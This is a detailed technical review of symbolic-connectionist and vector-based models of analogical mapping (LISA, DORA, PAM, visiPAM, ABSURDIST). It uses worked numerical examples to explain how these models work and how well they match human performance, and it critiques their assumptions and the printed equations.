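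One solution is to multiply vectors. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the lover role be (1, 0) and the beloved role (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is the table of all products of their components. Adding the tables for John-as-lover and Mary-as-beloved represents "John loves Mary" as a table with John in the first column and Mary in the second. The table for "Mary loves John" has the columns swapped. STAR, a model by Graeme Halford and colleagues, multiplies a vector for the relation itself by the vectors of all its fillers. With ten numbers per vector, a relation between two things needs 1,000 cells and a relation among four needs 100,000. Halford's group used this growth to explain why people struggle with relations among many things at once. DRAMA, a later model, avoids the growth by using holographic representations, which compress each product to the length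 of the original vectors, but the fillers can then be recovered only approximately.

Hummel and Holyoak object that multiplying fillers by roles loses similarity. The dot product of two tensor products is the dot product of the fillers multiplied by that of the roles. For John-as-lover and John-as-beloved this is 5 × 0 = 0, so their similarity is zero even though John is in both. Overlapping roles would restore some similarity but make it less clear who fills which role. Hummel and Holyoak think this tradeoff applies to any code of this kind.

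### LISA: binding by firing together

Hummel and Holyoak's model, LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), uses timing to bind each role to the object that fills it. All objects and roles share one pool of semantic units. John activates *human*, *adult* and *male*, and the lover role activates units such as *emotion*, *positive* and *strong*. For "John loves Mary", the units for John fire in synchrony with those for the lover, alternating with the units for Mary, which fire in synchrony with those for the beloved. "Mary loves John" uses the same units in different pairings, so the representation of John is the same in either role.

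Suppose LISA has to map "John loves Mary" onto an analog with two statements, "Bill likes Susan" and "Peter fears Beth". The first analog is the driver, which produces patterns on the shared units. The second is the recipient, whose units compete to respond to those patterns.

When John-as-lover fires, John's features excite Bill and Peter equally, and more than Susan or Beth. The lover role shares the feature *emotion* with both liking and fearing but shares *positive* only with liking, so the liker unit becomes more active and suppresses the fearer unit. The unit for Bill-as-liker then receives more input than the competing unit for Peter-as-fearer and passes activation back down to Bill, which breaks the tie between Bill and Peter. Mary-as-beloved fires next, and Susan becomes more active than Beth for the same reasons.

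LISA then records the result by adjusting the connections between elements. A connection grows stronger if its two elements were active together and weaker if only one was active. Whenever one connection grows, competing connections shrink, which acts as a soft version of the one-to-one constraint. The learned connections guide later mappings. If the next proposition in the driver is "Mary gave John flowers", and the recipient contains both "Susan gave Bill candy" and "Beth gave Peter a watch", the existing links from Mary to Susan and John to Bill lead LISA to match the flowers with the candy. Without those links, the candy and the watch would be equally likely matches.

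A wrong first match can therefore lead to later errors. Consistent with this, experiments by Mark Keane and colleagues found that people map purely structural analogies more accurately when the order of the statements encourages a correct first match. There is no reason to expect this effect from a process that considers all possible matches at once, as ACME does.

LISA can also match statements with different numbers of roles, which neither SME nor ACME allows. Hummel and Holyoak give the example of matching "Abe is tall" and "Bill is short" to "Chris is taller than Dean", where Abe plainly corresponds to Chris. Because LISA describes each role by its features, *tall* can resemble the first role of *taller than*. Hummel and Holyoak present this as a thought experiment and give no data on how people handle such cases.

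### The predicted limit on working memory

Groups of units that take turns firing need separate time slots, which limits how many groups can fit. The limit is roughly the interval between one group's bursts divided by the length of a burst. Hummel and Holyoak estimate from recordings in the visual systems of cats and monkeys that four to six groups fit, with each burst lasting about 25 milliseconds and a full round taking 100 to 150 milliseconds. Each group represents one role with its filler, so a person should be able to hold four to six role bindings at once.

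"John loves Mary" takes two slots and "Mary gave John flowers" takes three. With five slots, LISA can process both statements before it updates its connections. With three, it must process one, update its connections, and then process the other. With two, it cannot reliably represent "Mary gave John flowers". LISA therefore cannot solve an analogy that requires considering more bindings together than it has slots, however long it runs. Hummel and Holyoak suggest that differences in this capacity partly explain why children can solve more complex analogies as they grow, and why some chimpanzees solve simple analogies but not complex ones.

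Nested propositions create a separate problem for LISA. In "Sam knows that John loves Mary", John and Mary must fire at different times to keep their roles distinct, but the whole clause must fire as a unit to fill the role of what Sam knows. LISA cannot do both at once, so it alternates between the two levels.

The specific number is less secure than the argument for a limit. The number comes from research on animal vision, and Hummel and Holyoak acknowledge that neuroscientists dispute whether synchrony binds anything in the brain. They don't insist on synchrony, but they claim that any temporary tag for binding must be independent of a unit's activation and that a realistic scheme will have a finite supply of tags. STAR also predicts a limit, from the size of its tensors, so evidence that people have one does not favour LISA over STAR.

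LISA uses the same units to search memory, so it can explain why similarity matters more for remembering an analogy than for using one. In a 1986 experiment by Keane, people tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that also harm healthy tissue. One to three days earlier, they had read a story with a parallel solution. The story was recalled by 88% of people when it was about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, and by 12% when it was about a general capturing a fortress. Once reminded of the story, about 86% found the solution in either case. In LISA, retrieval has to rely on existing connections, chiefly shared features, while mapping can build new ones. MAC/FAC and SME explain such findings with two different representations.

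### DORA: learning roles by comparing examples

Someone has to code relations such as *loves* and *likes* into LISA before it runs. Doumas and Hummel (2005), in *A Symbolic-Connectionist Model of Relation Discovery*, pointed out that relational models generally depended on a hand-coded vocabulary. This was a problem for a theory of human thought, because children seem to acquire relational thinking gradually. When children are shown a dog chasing a cat, and then a boy chasing a girl with a cat in the background, three-year-olds tend to match the first cat with the second, while five-year-olds tend to match it with the girl, who is also being chased.

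DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy) starts with objects as plain lists of features and learns roles by comparing them. *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts* (Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, 2008) gives the example of a child comparing a truck with an elephant. Shared features receive input from both objects, so they become about twice as active as the rest. DORA assigns a new unit to the most active features, and that unit can then attach to other objects as the property *big*. If the truck and the elephant were both moving, the first version of *big* will include motion until further comparisons remove it. Doumas and colleagues note that children's early relational concepts similarly include irrelevant features of the objects they were learned from.

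A relation between two things is then a pair of such roles. DORA learns *higher* and *lower* separately, and links them into *above* because they often occur together. Roles and objects now share the same features, so firing a role and its object at the same time would mix them up. DORA instead fires each role and then its object in close succession: *higher*, ball, *lower*, paddle.

Mapping in DORA works much as it does in LISA. A demanding test is a cross-mapping, in which each object looks like the one in the wrong role. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) describes such a test for relations DORA had learned itself. The experimenters used ten different pairs, each made up of two learned versions of one relation, such as *taller*, and DORA matched the objects by role. The test shows that learned roles can override resemblance between objects, but it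 reveals little about how different two relations can be and still match, because both sides always had the same relation.

### Hand-chosen features and DORA's answer

These models keep much of structure-mapping theory. Parsons and Davies (2022) count LISA among the architectures that descend from Gentner's theory. LISA and DORA still represent an analog as statements with roles, and they keep the one-to-one constraint and parallel connectivity, though only as soft constraints. They no longer require matched relations to be identical. Systematicity is also less direct. LISA has no bonus for depth, but if it has matched "Sam knows that John loves Mary" to "Joe knows that Bill likes Susan", the link between the embedded statements helps it match John to Bill.

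Graded matching depends on the quality of the features it compares, and in most of this work the modeller chose them. "John loves Mary" matches "Bill likes Susan" because the modeller gave the feature *positive* to loving and liking but not to fearing. That choice is sensible, but it largely decides the outcome, and Lu and colleagues extend the tailorability criticism to such features. The criticism also applies to the first version of DORA. It learned to turn features into roles, but Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* that the 2008 simulations relied mainly on hand-coded relational features, so DORA could learn *higher* as a role because its inputs already contained a feature for being higher.

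Their remedy starts from magnitudes. Suppose more units are active for a larger value, so that an object at position 7 on a scale activates seven units and one at position 4 activates four. Subtracting one pattern from the other, unit by unit, and adding up the differences gives

E = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = 7 − 4 = 3

The total is positive whenever the first value is larger, negative whenever it is smaller, and zero whenever the two are equal. DORA has a small circuit whose units learn, without feedback, to respond to these three cases. These units supply features for *more*, *less* and *same*, which DORA can combine with a dimension. For example, *more* combined with height makes *above*, and *more* combined with distance along the horizontal makes *right of*.

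The 2022 model used relations learned this way to move from one video game to another. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball at bricks above, while in Pong the paddle is at the side and moves up and down. DORA first learned relations from simple images. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022) adds that relations learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures, carried over to Breakout without further experience. DORA then learned which relations should guide its moves in Breakout through reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour according to reward. It generalised to Pong on first exposure. By mapping left and right onto above and below, it could turn "keep the paddle horizontally aligned with the ball" into the vertical rule that Pong requires. When Doumas and colleagues removed the structured format from DORA's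 representations, the transfer failed.

That control links the transfer to role binding. However, the two games are nearly the same game turned on its side, and a preprocessor had already divided the screen into objects and measured their sizes and positions. DORA learned what *above* means from those measurements, but it did not have to learn to identify objects such as the ball.

The circuit also works only where there is a magnitude to compare, such as height or size. It is much less clear what it would compare to get relations like *heal*, *cause* or *betray*, which are common in stories and arguments. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that DORA learns structured statements of the kind LISA needs, but they find no model in this tradition that can form its own inputs from perception or language across an open-ended range of subjects.

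## PAM: mapping with vectors for concepts and relations

PAM (Probabilistic Analogical Mapping) gets its relations from word embeddings, which exist for words on almost any subject, so unlike DORA it doesn't need magnitudes to compare. Because an embedding represents a single word, PAM first needs a way to turn two embeddings into a vector for the relation between them.

### Relations as differences between word vectors

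The oldest method represents the relation between A and B as the difference vector B − A. Two relations are similar if their difference vectors point the same way. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson treated concepts as points in a space and a four-term analogy as a parallelogram, in which the step from A to B matches the step from C to D. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, who developed Word2vec, found similar parallelograms among word embeddings. For example, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*.

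Lu and colleagues report that this works to some extent for closely related concepts but is unreliable for distant ones, and cite tests by Tal Linzen (2016) and by Joshua Peterson, Dawn Chen and Thomas Griffiths (2020). An invented example with two numbers per word shows one way it can fail. The first number stands for affection and the second for wealth, so *love* is (1, 0), *hate* is (−1, 0), *rich* is (0, 1) and *poor* is (0, −1). Subtraction gives (−2, 0) for love–hate and (0, −2) for rich–poor. Both pairs are opposites, but these vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. The difference vector shows which features changed, and distant analogies are those in which different features change.

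Subtraction also treats every relation as one-way. Reversing a pair reverses the sign of its vector, so hot–cold and cold–hot have a similarity of −1, even though each word is the opposite of the other.

### How BART learns a relation

PAM uses relation vectors from BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), an earlier model from the same research group. BART learns one relation at a time from labelled word pairs, typically about 20 that have the relation and 70 that don't. Its input for each pair is the two words' embeddings joined end to end, 600 numbers in total. It learns in three stages.

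The first stage deals with the love–hate problem. BART calculates how much the two words differ on each feature, sorts the features from largest difference to smallest, and adds a second copy of both embeddings in that order. Suppose two words have the embeddings (2, 7, 6) and (1, 2, 4). The differences are 1, 5 and 2, so the sorted copies are (7, 6, 2) and (2, 4, 1). For another pair, (5, 3, 8) and (3, 2, 3), the differences are 2, 1 and 5, so the sorted copies are (8, 5, 3) and (3, 3, 2). The largest difference was in the second feature for one pair and the third for the other, but it now comes first in both. A learner can therefore find that opposites differ greatly on some feature, without knowing in advance whether that feature concerns emotion or money.

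The second stage selects from the resulting 1,200 numbers. BART fits a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features, with a penalty (the elastic net) that reduces many of the weights to zero. The third stage fits a Bayesian logistic regression to the features that remain. Instead of a single set of weights **w**, this gives a probability distribution over possible weights, and BART averages its prediction over that distribution:

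P(relation | word 1, word 2) = ∫ P(relation | word 1, word 2, **w**) P(**w** | training examples) d**w**

This stage starts with the prior assumption that each feature's weight for the second word is the negative of its weight for the first. BART therefore begins by contrasting the words, as subtraction does, but with weights suited to the particular relation.

Lu and colleagues trained BART on 135 relations, including category and member (fruit–apple), part and whole (finger–hand) and contrast (hot–cold). Swapping the weights for the two words gives the converse of each relation, such as member and category, bringing the total to 270. The relation vector for any pair of words lists the probabilities that the pair has each of these relations. Each number in the vector therefore has a meaning a person can name, unlike the numbers in a Word2vec embedding. A pair whose relation BART never learned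 still gets a vector, because the pair partly fits several relations BART did learn.

For PAM, Lu and colleagues added 270 more numbers, each the probability that the first word fills the first role of a relation. In mammal–dog, for instance, *mammal* should score highly as the category. BART learns relations first and extracts roles from them, whereas DORA learns roles and then links them into relations. The model also raises the relation probabilities to the fifth power, which makes the most probable relations dominate any comparison. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.59, while 0.5 becomes 0.03.

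### Two graphs and one objective

PAM represents each analog as a graph. The nodes are words, each with its Word2vec embedding, and the edges are directed links between words, each with its BART vector. When an analog is a list of words, PAM links every pair in both directions. For sentences it uses one-way links. "Dog chases cat" has edges from *dog* to *chase*, from *chase* to *cat* and from *dog* to *cat*, and in "cat chases dog" these edges are reversed.

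*Chase* is a node in PAM, whereas in SME or LISA it would be a relation. The edge from *dog* to *cat* depends only on what those two words mean, so it is the same whether the dog chases the cat or adopts it. In the water example, no relation vector computed from *beaker* and *vial* could represent that the pressure is higher in the beaker, so PAM would need *pressure* as another node. An edge also can't have four roles, as FLOW does, because it always connects two words.

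The mapping matrix **m** gives the probability of each correspondence. Let i and j be words in the source and i′ and j′ words in the target. PAM looks for the mapping with the highest value of

Σ m(i, i′) · m(j, j′) · S(edge i→j, edge i′→j′) + α Σ m(i, i′) · S(word i, word i′)

S is cosine similarity after a normalisation step explained below. The first sum covers every pairing of a source edge with a target edge. It is large when similar edges connect words that the mapping pairs up, which makes it a graded form of parallel connectivity. The second sum adds the similarity of the paired words, and α sets its weight. Each row and column of **m** must add up to 1, so each word's one full match is spread over its possible partners. As in ACME, one-to-one matching is a soft constraint.

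### Raising beta in small steps

The first sum multiplies two unknown probabilities, so the value of each pair depends on the other pairs, the difficulty described earlier. PAM handles this with a computer vision algorithm that Gold and Rangarajan (1996) developed in *A Graduated Assignment Algorithm for Graph Matching* to find objects in images. The algorithm temporarily treats the current mapping as correct, which gives each pair a fixed score and makes the problem easy to solve. The solution gives a better mapping, which is used to compute new scores, and the process repeats.

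The fixed score, or support, for pairing i with i′ is

Q(i, i′) = Σ m(j, j′) · S(edge i→j, edge i′→j′) + α · S(word i, word i′)

where the sum covers all the *other* words j and j′. PAM then repeats four steps 500 times:

1. Calculate Q for every pair from the current mapping.
2. Replace each m(i, i′) with exp(β · Q(i, i′)).
3. Divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum.
4. Increase β by a tenth of its starting value.

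The exponential makes every entry positive and widens the gaps between them, and β controls by how much. With a small β, the mapping stays vague, so an early mistake can still be corrected. As β rises, the entries move towards 0 or 1. Step 3 relies on Richard Sinkhorn's theorem that alternately normalising the rows and columns of a positive square matrix eventually makes each row and each column add up to 1.

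Lu and colleagues use the source weapon : gun : rifle and the target mammal : dog : beagle as an illustration. Each word names a broader category than the next. Weapon–gun on its own could match either mammal–dog or dog–beagle, so a solver has to combine several relations. The similarities used here are invented. Two edges have a similarity of 0.9 if both run from broader to narrower or both from narrower to broader, and 0.2 if they run in opposite directions. To keep the arithmetic short, this example sets α to 0, starts β at 3, and omits the preliminary normalisation.

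All nine entries of **m** start at 1/3. Both edges from *weapon* and both edges from *mammal* run from broader to narrower, so the support for weapon–mammal is 4 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 1.20. *Dog* has one edge in each direction, so the support for weapon–dog is (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) × 1/3 = 0.73. The support for weapon–beagle is 0.27. *Gun*, in the middle, has a support of 0.73 with each of its three possible partners.

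The exponentials for *weapon* are 36.6, 9.0 and 2.2, and dividing by their sum gives 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The row for *gun* stays at 0.33 throughout, and the row for *rifle* is the mirror image of the first. The column for *dog* now contains 0.19, 0.33 and 0.19. Dividing by their sum raises gun–dog to 0.47, although nothing in the scores favoured it. *Gun* gets *dog* because the other two words have better offers elsewhere. From the second pass on, the edges favour gun–dog as well:

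| Pair | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weapon–mammal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| weapon–dog | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| weapon–beagle | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| gun–mammal | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| gun–dog | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

With ten words on each side, 500 passes take about 4 million edge comparisons. With twenty words, they take about 72 million, a tiny fraction of the number of possible assignments. However, PAM isn't guaranteed to find the best mapping. Gold and Rangarajan tested their version on random graphs with 100 nodes, deleting a tenth of the nodes and shuffling the rest. In graphs where 16% of node pairs had a link, it mislabelled fewer than 1% of the remaining nodes.

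### Two errors in the printed equations

Anyone who programs PAM directly from the paper will have trouble with the sign of one term. Lu and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as the negative of the objective above, *minus* (1/β) Σ m log m. The same term has a plus sign in *A Convergence Proof for the Softassign Quadratic Assignment Algorithm*, by Rangarajan, Yuille and colleagues.

The sign matters because it determines the update. Hold Q fixed and minimise −Σ m Q + (1/β) Σ m log m, subject to the constraints on rows and columns. Setting the derivative for one entry to zero gives

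−Q + (1/β)(log m + 1) = a constant for that row and column

so m is proportional to exp(βQ), apart from the row and column factors. This is step 2. With the printed minus sign, the same calculation gives exp(−βQ), which would pair *weapon* with *beagle*.

The loop implements the plus sign. Gold and Rangarajan explain that the term pushes the solution away from all-or-nothing matches, and its influence shrinks as β grows, so the mappings become more definite. The minus sign fits Lu and colleagues' description of the term as a prior that favours definite mappings. Σ m log m is 0 when every entry is 0 or 1 and negative otherwise, so subtracting it penalises vague mappings. But that penalty would fade as β rises, which doesn't match the loop's behaviour.

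The other error is in the printed pseudo-code, which gives Q(i, i′) as a sum over i and i′ as well as j and j′. Q would then be the same for all nine pairs, and the mapping would stay at its starting value of 1/3. A program that did this could not have produced the accuracy that Lu and colleagues report, so these look like errors in the paper rather than in their simulations.

PAM also differs from the original algorithm in that its printed loop normalises rows and columns only once per pass. Gold and Rangarajan allowed up to 30 rounds and found that stopping after one worked less well. The convergence proof also assumes that the rows and columns add up to exactly 1. Lu and colleagues rely instead on their finding that 500 passes gave stable mappings in their simulations, so the difference, whether or not it is deliberate, has been harmless so far.

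### The triplet experiment

Lu and colleagues recruited 1,329 people online and excluded 49 who said they had been distracted. Each person solved only two problems, one of each type, so they had little chance to learn the pattern. In both problems, they dragged three shuffled words under three fixed ones. One type used category triplets like the example above. The other used a part, an object and a location, such as fin : fish : ocean and engine : car : garage. Each type had twelve triplets, which combine into 132 ordered pairs.

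An answer counted as correct only if all three words were right, which random guessing would achieve one time in six. On category triplets people scored 0.74 and PAM scored 0.83. On the other type people scored 0.79 and PAM 0.89. Lu and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have tried very hard. PAM also had an advantage over people, because Lu and colleagues searched for the value of α that gave the highest accuracy on this task and chose 0.1. They confirmed the fifth power with a similar search.

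The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence than the total. On category triplets, PAM was least accurate on the middle word. People also did worse on the middle word than on the first or last, but only the difference from the first was statistically reliable. In the invented example, *gun* began with equal support for every partner, which suggests why the middle word is harder. On part–object–location triplets, both PAM and people did worst on the part.

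Relation vectors were essential for the category problems. PAM scored 0.33 with word similarity alone and 0.35 with word-vector differences as edges. The other type was much easier to solve without good relations, since PAM scored 0.67 with word similarity alone. But BART was trained on category and part–whole relations, so these problems test whether PAM can combine relations BART has learned. They are weaker evidence about relations outside the training set.

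### Why PAM beat an exhaustive search

Lu and colleagues built a program that tries all six possible mappings between two sets of three words. For each analog, it joined the BART vectors for the first and second words, the second and third, and the first and third into one long vector. It then chose the order of the target words that gave the highest cosine similarity between the two long vectors. It scored 0.69 on category triplets, 0.14 below PAM.

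PAM's approximate search can beat a complete one only because the two procedures score mappings differently. Lu and colleagues attribute PAM's advantage to a normalisation step from *Balanced Graph Matching*, a 2006 paper by Timothee Cour and colleagues. Before the loop starts, PAM rescales the similarities so that each edge's similarities to the edges of the other analog add up to the same total. Suppose one edge has similarities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 to three candidates, and another has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by the totals reduces the first edge's similarities to 0.33 each, but leaves the second edge's best candidate at 0.8. An edge that is similar to every candidate is weak evidence about which words correspond, so PAM gives it less influence, whereas the exhaustive program counted all relations equally.

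The supplementary results complicate this explanation:

| Edge vectors, category triplets | Exhaustive search | PAM |
|---|---|---|
| Word-vector differences | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| BART, relation probabilities only | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| BART, role probabilities only | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| BART, both | 0.69 | 0.83 |

With relation probabilities alone, PAM did worse than the exhaustive search, so any gain from its scoring method appears only when the vectors include roles. Word similarity cannot explain PAM's advantage, because PAM still scored 0.82 without it. But PAM also compares each relation in both directions, while the exhaustive program used only one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. Testing all six mappings with PAM's own objective, with and without normalisation, would show whether normalisation is responsible.

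### Science analogies, metaphors and stories

Peter Turney published a harder set of problems in 2008. It contains ten science analogies, including one between water flow and heat transfer, and ten everyday metaphors, such as time as money. Each analog is a list of five to nine words with no other text. For the solar system and the atom, one list is *solar system, sun, planet, mass, attracts, revolves, gravity* and the other is *atom, nucleus, electron, charge, attracts, revolves, electromagnetism*.

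Turney's 22 participants matched 88% of the words correctly, and PAM matched 85%. PAM scored lower on the science analogies than on the metaphors (79% against 90%), as people did (85% against 91%). BART had not been trained on any of the word pairs. But relations matter less here than in the category triplets. PAM matched 77% of the words using word similarity alone and 67% using relations alone. Some words, like *attracts* and *revolves*, appear in both lists, so they can be matched without any analogy.

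Turney's own program, the Latent Relation Mapping Engine, scored 92%, better than either. It searches a large collection of text for the words that connect each pair of terms, and treats two pairs as similar if the same words often connect both. It therefore gets relations from text that mentions both terms, whereas BART has to infer a relation from the separate meanings of two words.

Without sentences stating how the words are related, PAM made mistakes when mapping the solar system to the atom. It paired *solar system* with *electron* and *sun* with *atom*. When Lu and colleagues added one-way edges for statements such as "planet revolves sun", PAM matched all seven words correctly.

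Lu and colleagues also tried PAM on two complete texts, the story of the general and the fortress and the problem of the doctor and the tumour. PAM found all seven correspondences on which people generally agree, including army–ray and fortress–tumour. It found four of the seven using only word similarity, three using only relations, and two when word-vector differences replaced BART's vectors. PAM can't leave a word unmatched, so it matched *dictator*, *landmines* and *roads* arbitrarily. Gold and Rangarajan's algorithm avoids this with an extra row and column for elements that have no counterpart, and Lu and colleagues suggest adding something similar.

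### The same algorithm on pictures

PAM's loop doesn't depend on where the vectors come from. *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (Webb, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces visiPAM, a version for images in which the nodes are parts of an object and the edges are spatial relations between them. The vectors for the parts come from a vision network trained to fill in hidden patches of images. The objective is the same except that it averages the two sums and weights the one for relations by 1 − α and the one for parts by α, so α = 0 uses only relations and α = 1 uses only the appearance of parts.

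In one task, the model receives two photographs of cats or two of horses, with up to ten body parts marked on each. The parts are labelled in the first photograph, and the model has to transfer the labels to the second. The previous best system, a neural network trained on 37,330 such problems, labelled 46.6% of the parts correctly. VisiPAM, with no training on the task, labelled 63.2% correctly, and it did about as well mapping cats onto horses (67.9%). On the same-animal problems, its score fell to 55.5% when it used only appearance and 47.8% when it used only spatial relations.

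VisiPAM often confused left and right feet, and its accuracy on photographs of aeroplanes was only 42.5%. It used two-dimensional spatial relations, and the positions of an aeroplane's parts in a picture vary greatly with the viewing angle.

A second version used three-dimensional models of objects, which allowed a comparison with people on stranger analogies. Participants saw two markers on a chair, for example, and moved two matching markers to the corresponding places on a horse. There is no single right answer. Some people put the back of the chair at the horse's head and others at its back. Webb and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the average human placement:

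| Comparison | Individual people | VisiPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Two animals or two man-made objects | 8 pixels | 19 pixels |
| One animal and one man-made object | 32 pixels | 38 pixels |

Both people and the model varied more when the objects came from different categories, and for both the effect was larger when the target was an animal. Webb and colleagues conclude that visiPAM comes close to human performance. That is fair for comparisons between categories, but within a category, the model's distance from the human average was more than twice that of a typical person. The result for animals is still notable because the network that supplied the part vectors had trained only on man-made objects.

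### What people still have to supply

PAM doesn't require anyone to choose the features of each relation by hand, as LISA's modellers did, but people still make several other choices that affect the result.

Researchers chose the 135 relations that BART learns and collected labelled examples of each. BART's vectors can describe any other relation only as a mixture of these, so the choice of relations matters, much as the choice of spatial vocabulary does in CogSketch. PAM did poorly with word-vector differences in place of BART's vectors, which shows how much it depends on this training.

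Someone also has to choose the words and links. Turney's problems are lists of equal length with the irrelevant words already removed. For the story of the general, software extracted the keywords, but Lu and colleagues changed *general* to *commander* and *mines* to *landmines*, because *general* and *mines* have unrelated meanings that would affect their embeddings. They also added the statements "commander controls army" and "doctor uses rays" by hand, as obvious inferences from the text.

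In 1986 Gentner and Cecile Toupin told children a story about a seal, a penguin and a dog, and had them act it out again with other animals. In one version the seal was jealous, which explained its later behaviour, and the story ended with a moral. In the other version the seal was strong instead. Children did better with the first version, which Gentner and Toupin took as evidence for systematicity. PAM reproduces this advantage without any higher-order relations. When the new animals resembled none of the old ones, it matched all three characters in the first version and an average of 1.3 in the second. However, its inputs differed only in that they included *jealous* as a keyword but not *strong*. Two keyword-extraction programs supported that choice, since *jealous* occurs twice in the story and *strong* once. The simulation shows that an extra informative word can produce the effect,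 but not that this is why the children did better.

The same simulation used α = 2 for children aged four to six and α = 1 for those aged eight to ten, so the simulated younger children relied more on how similar the animals were. This is a reasonable hypothesis about development, but PAM does not explain why α should fall with age. It also has no way to set α for a new problem. The value was 0.1 for the triplets and 1 for Turney's set, and Lu and colleagues leave a method for setting the balance automatically to future work.

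PAM also stops once it has a mapping. In the water example, it might pair *pressure* with *temperature*, but it has no statement like W3 to carry over to heat. Lu and colleagues propose copying sentences from the source and substituting the matched words. "The commander divides the army" becomes "The doctor divides the ray", which is most of the solution to the tumour problem. But the source sentence has to come from the text, because the graph does not contain it.

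## Alignment from similarities within each domain

PAM relies on relation vectors that BART learned from labelled examples, and it also compares the words of one analog directly with those of the other. Some models instead use only the similarities between items within each domain. They put these similarities in one table per domain and look for the pairing of items that makes the two tables agree best.

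Let X(i, j) be the similarity of items i and j in the first domain, and Y the corresponding table for the second. A mapping π gives each item i a partner π(i). Its cost, added up over every pair of items, is

Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]²

and the best mapping has the lowest cost. Expanding the square gives ΣX² + ΣY² − 2ΣXY. Reordering the items doesn't change the first two sums, so the best mapping is also the one with the largest sum of products. That sum has the same form as the relational part of PAM's objective, with a product of two similarities in place of a comparison of two relation vectors. As Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, explain, this is the quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general.

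### Three words and three groups of pictures

Suppose a text model gives *cat* and *dog* a similarity of 0.8, *cat* and *airplane* 0.1, and *dog* and *airplane* 0.3. A vision model has three unlabelled groups of pictures, with similarities of 0.7 for P and R, 0.4 for Q and R, and 0.2 for P and Q. No number compares a word with a picture. There are six possible mappings:

| cat | dog | airplane | Squared differences (cat–dog, cat–airplane, dog–airplane) | Cost |
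|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | R | Q | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.03 |
| R | P | Q | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Q | R | P | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.33 |
| R | Q | P | 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Q | P | R | 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.61 |
| P | Q | R | 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.01 | 0.73 |

The airplane is easy to match because it is unlike both animals. Telling the cat from the dog depends only on the dog being slightly more similar to the airplane than the cat is. If the similarity of Q and R were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the second mapping would fit better.

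### ABSURDIST

ABSURDIST, one of the first programs of this kind, finds corresponding concepts in two systems using only the distances between concepts within each system. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) presented it in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* as a reply to a philosophical objection. If a concept gets its meaning from its place among other concepts, two people with different beliefs might seem unable to share any concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that appealing to similar concepts doesn't help, because similarity presupposes that some parts are identical. Gentner required identical relations for much the same reason.

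Like ACME, ABSURDIST has a unit for each possible correspondence, here with an activation C between 0 and 1. For two systems of n items, the net input to the unit that pairs q with x is

N = 0.4 R − 0.6 I

I is the average activation of the rival units, those that give q or x a different partner. R is the support from the distances:

R(q, x) = Σ S(d(q, r), d(x, y)) · C(r, y) / (n − 1)

The sum covers all other items r and y, and S is exp(−|difference|), so equal distances score 1. A pair therefore gains support when q and x are at similar distances from items that already seem to correspond. A positive N moves the activation towards 1 by N(1 − C), and a negative N moves it towards 0 by N · C.

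Suppose three items q, r and s have distances of 7 (q–r), 9 (q–s) and 4 (r–s), and x, y and z are an exact copy. All nine units start near 0.5, so I is 0.5 for each. The support for q–x is (1 + 0.135 + 0.135 + 1) × 0.5 / 2 = 0.57, while the wrong pair q–y gets 0.30. Both net inputs are negative, so the activations fall to 0.46 and 0.41. But the wrong pairs fall faster and so inhibit the right ones less, and q–x rises from the fourth cycle on.

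To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, copied them, and shifted each copy slightly. With noise of 0.3%, ABSURDIST recovered every correspondence in fewer than half of the runs with three points, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with fifteen. Adding points creates more possible mismatches, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of distances. Even a small increase in noise, to 0.6%, cut the success rate with fifteen points to only 17%. That is still far above chance (less than one in a trillion), but people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%. The sensitivity to noise comes partly from the function S, which reduces the similarity of two distances to 0.05 if they differ by 3 units on a map 1,000 units wide.

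### How much information the tables contain

Sets of points copied from one another will have similar tables. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether concepts learned from separate sources do too. They built one set of embeddings from web text, one from the objects that appear together in photographs, and one from the sounds that occur together in video clips. They then scored mappings by alignment correlation, which is the rank correlation between the cells of the two similarity tables after the mapping has put both tables in the same order.

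The researchers sampled up to 10,000 mappings for each number of correct pairs. More accurate mappings had higher alignment correlations. Accuracy and alignment correlation were correlated at 0.99 for text and images, and at 0.92 for each combination with audio. For text and images, this figure rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the alignment correlation by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups lowered it by 1.31%.

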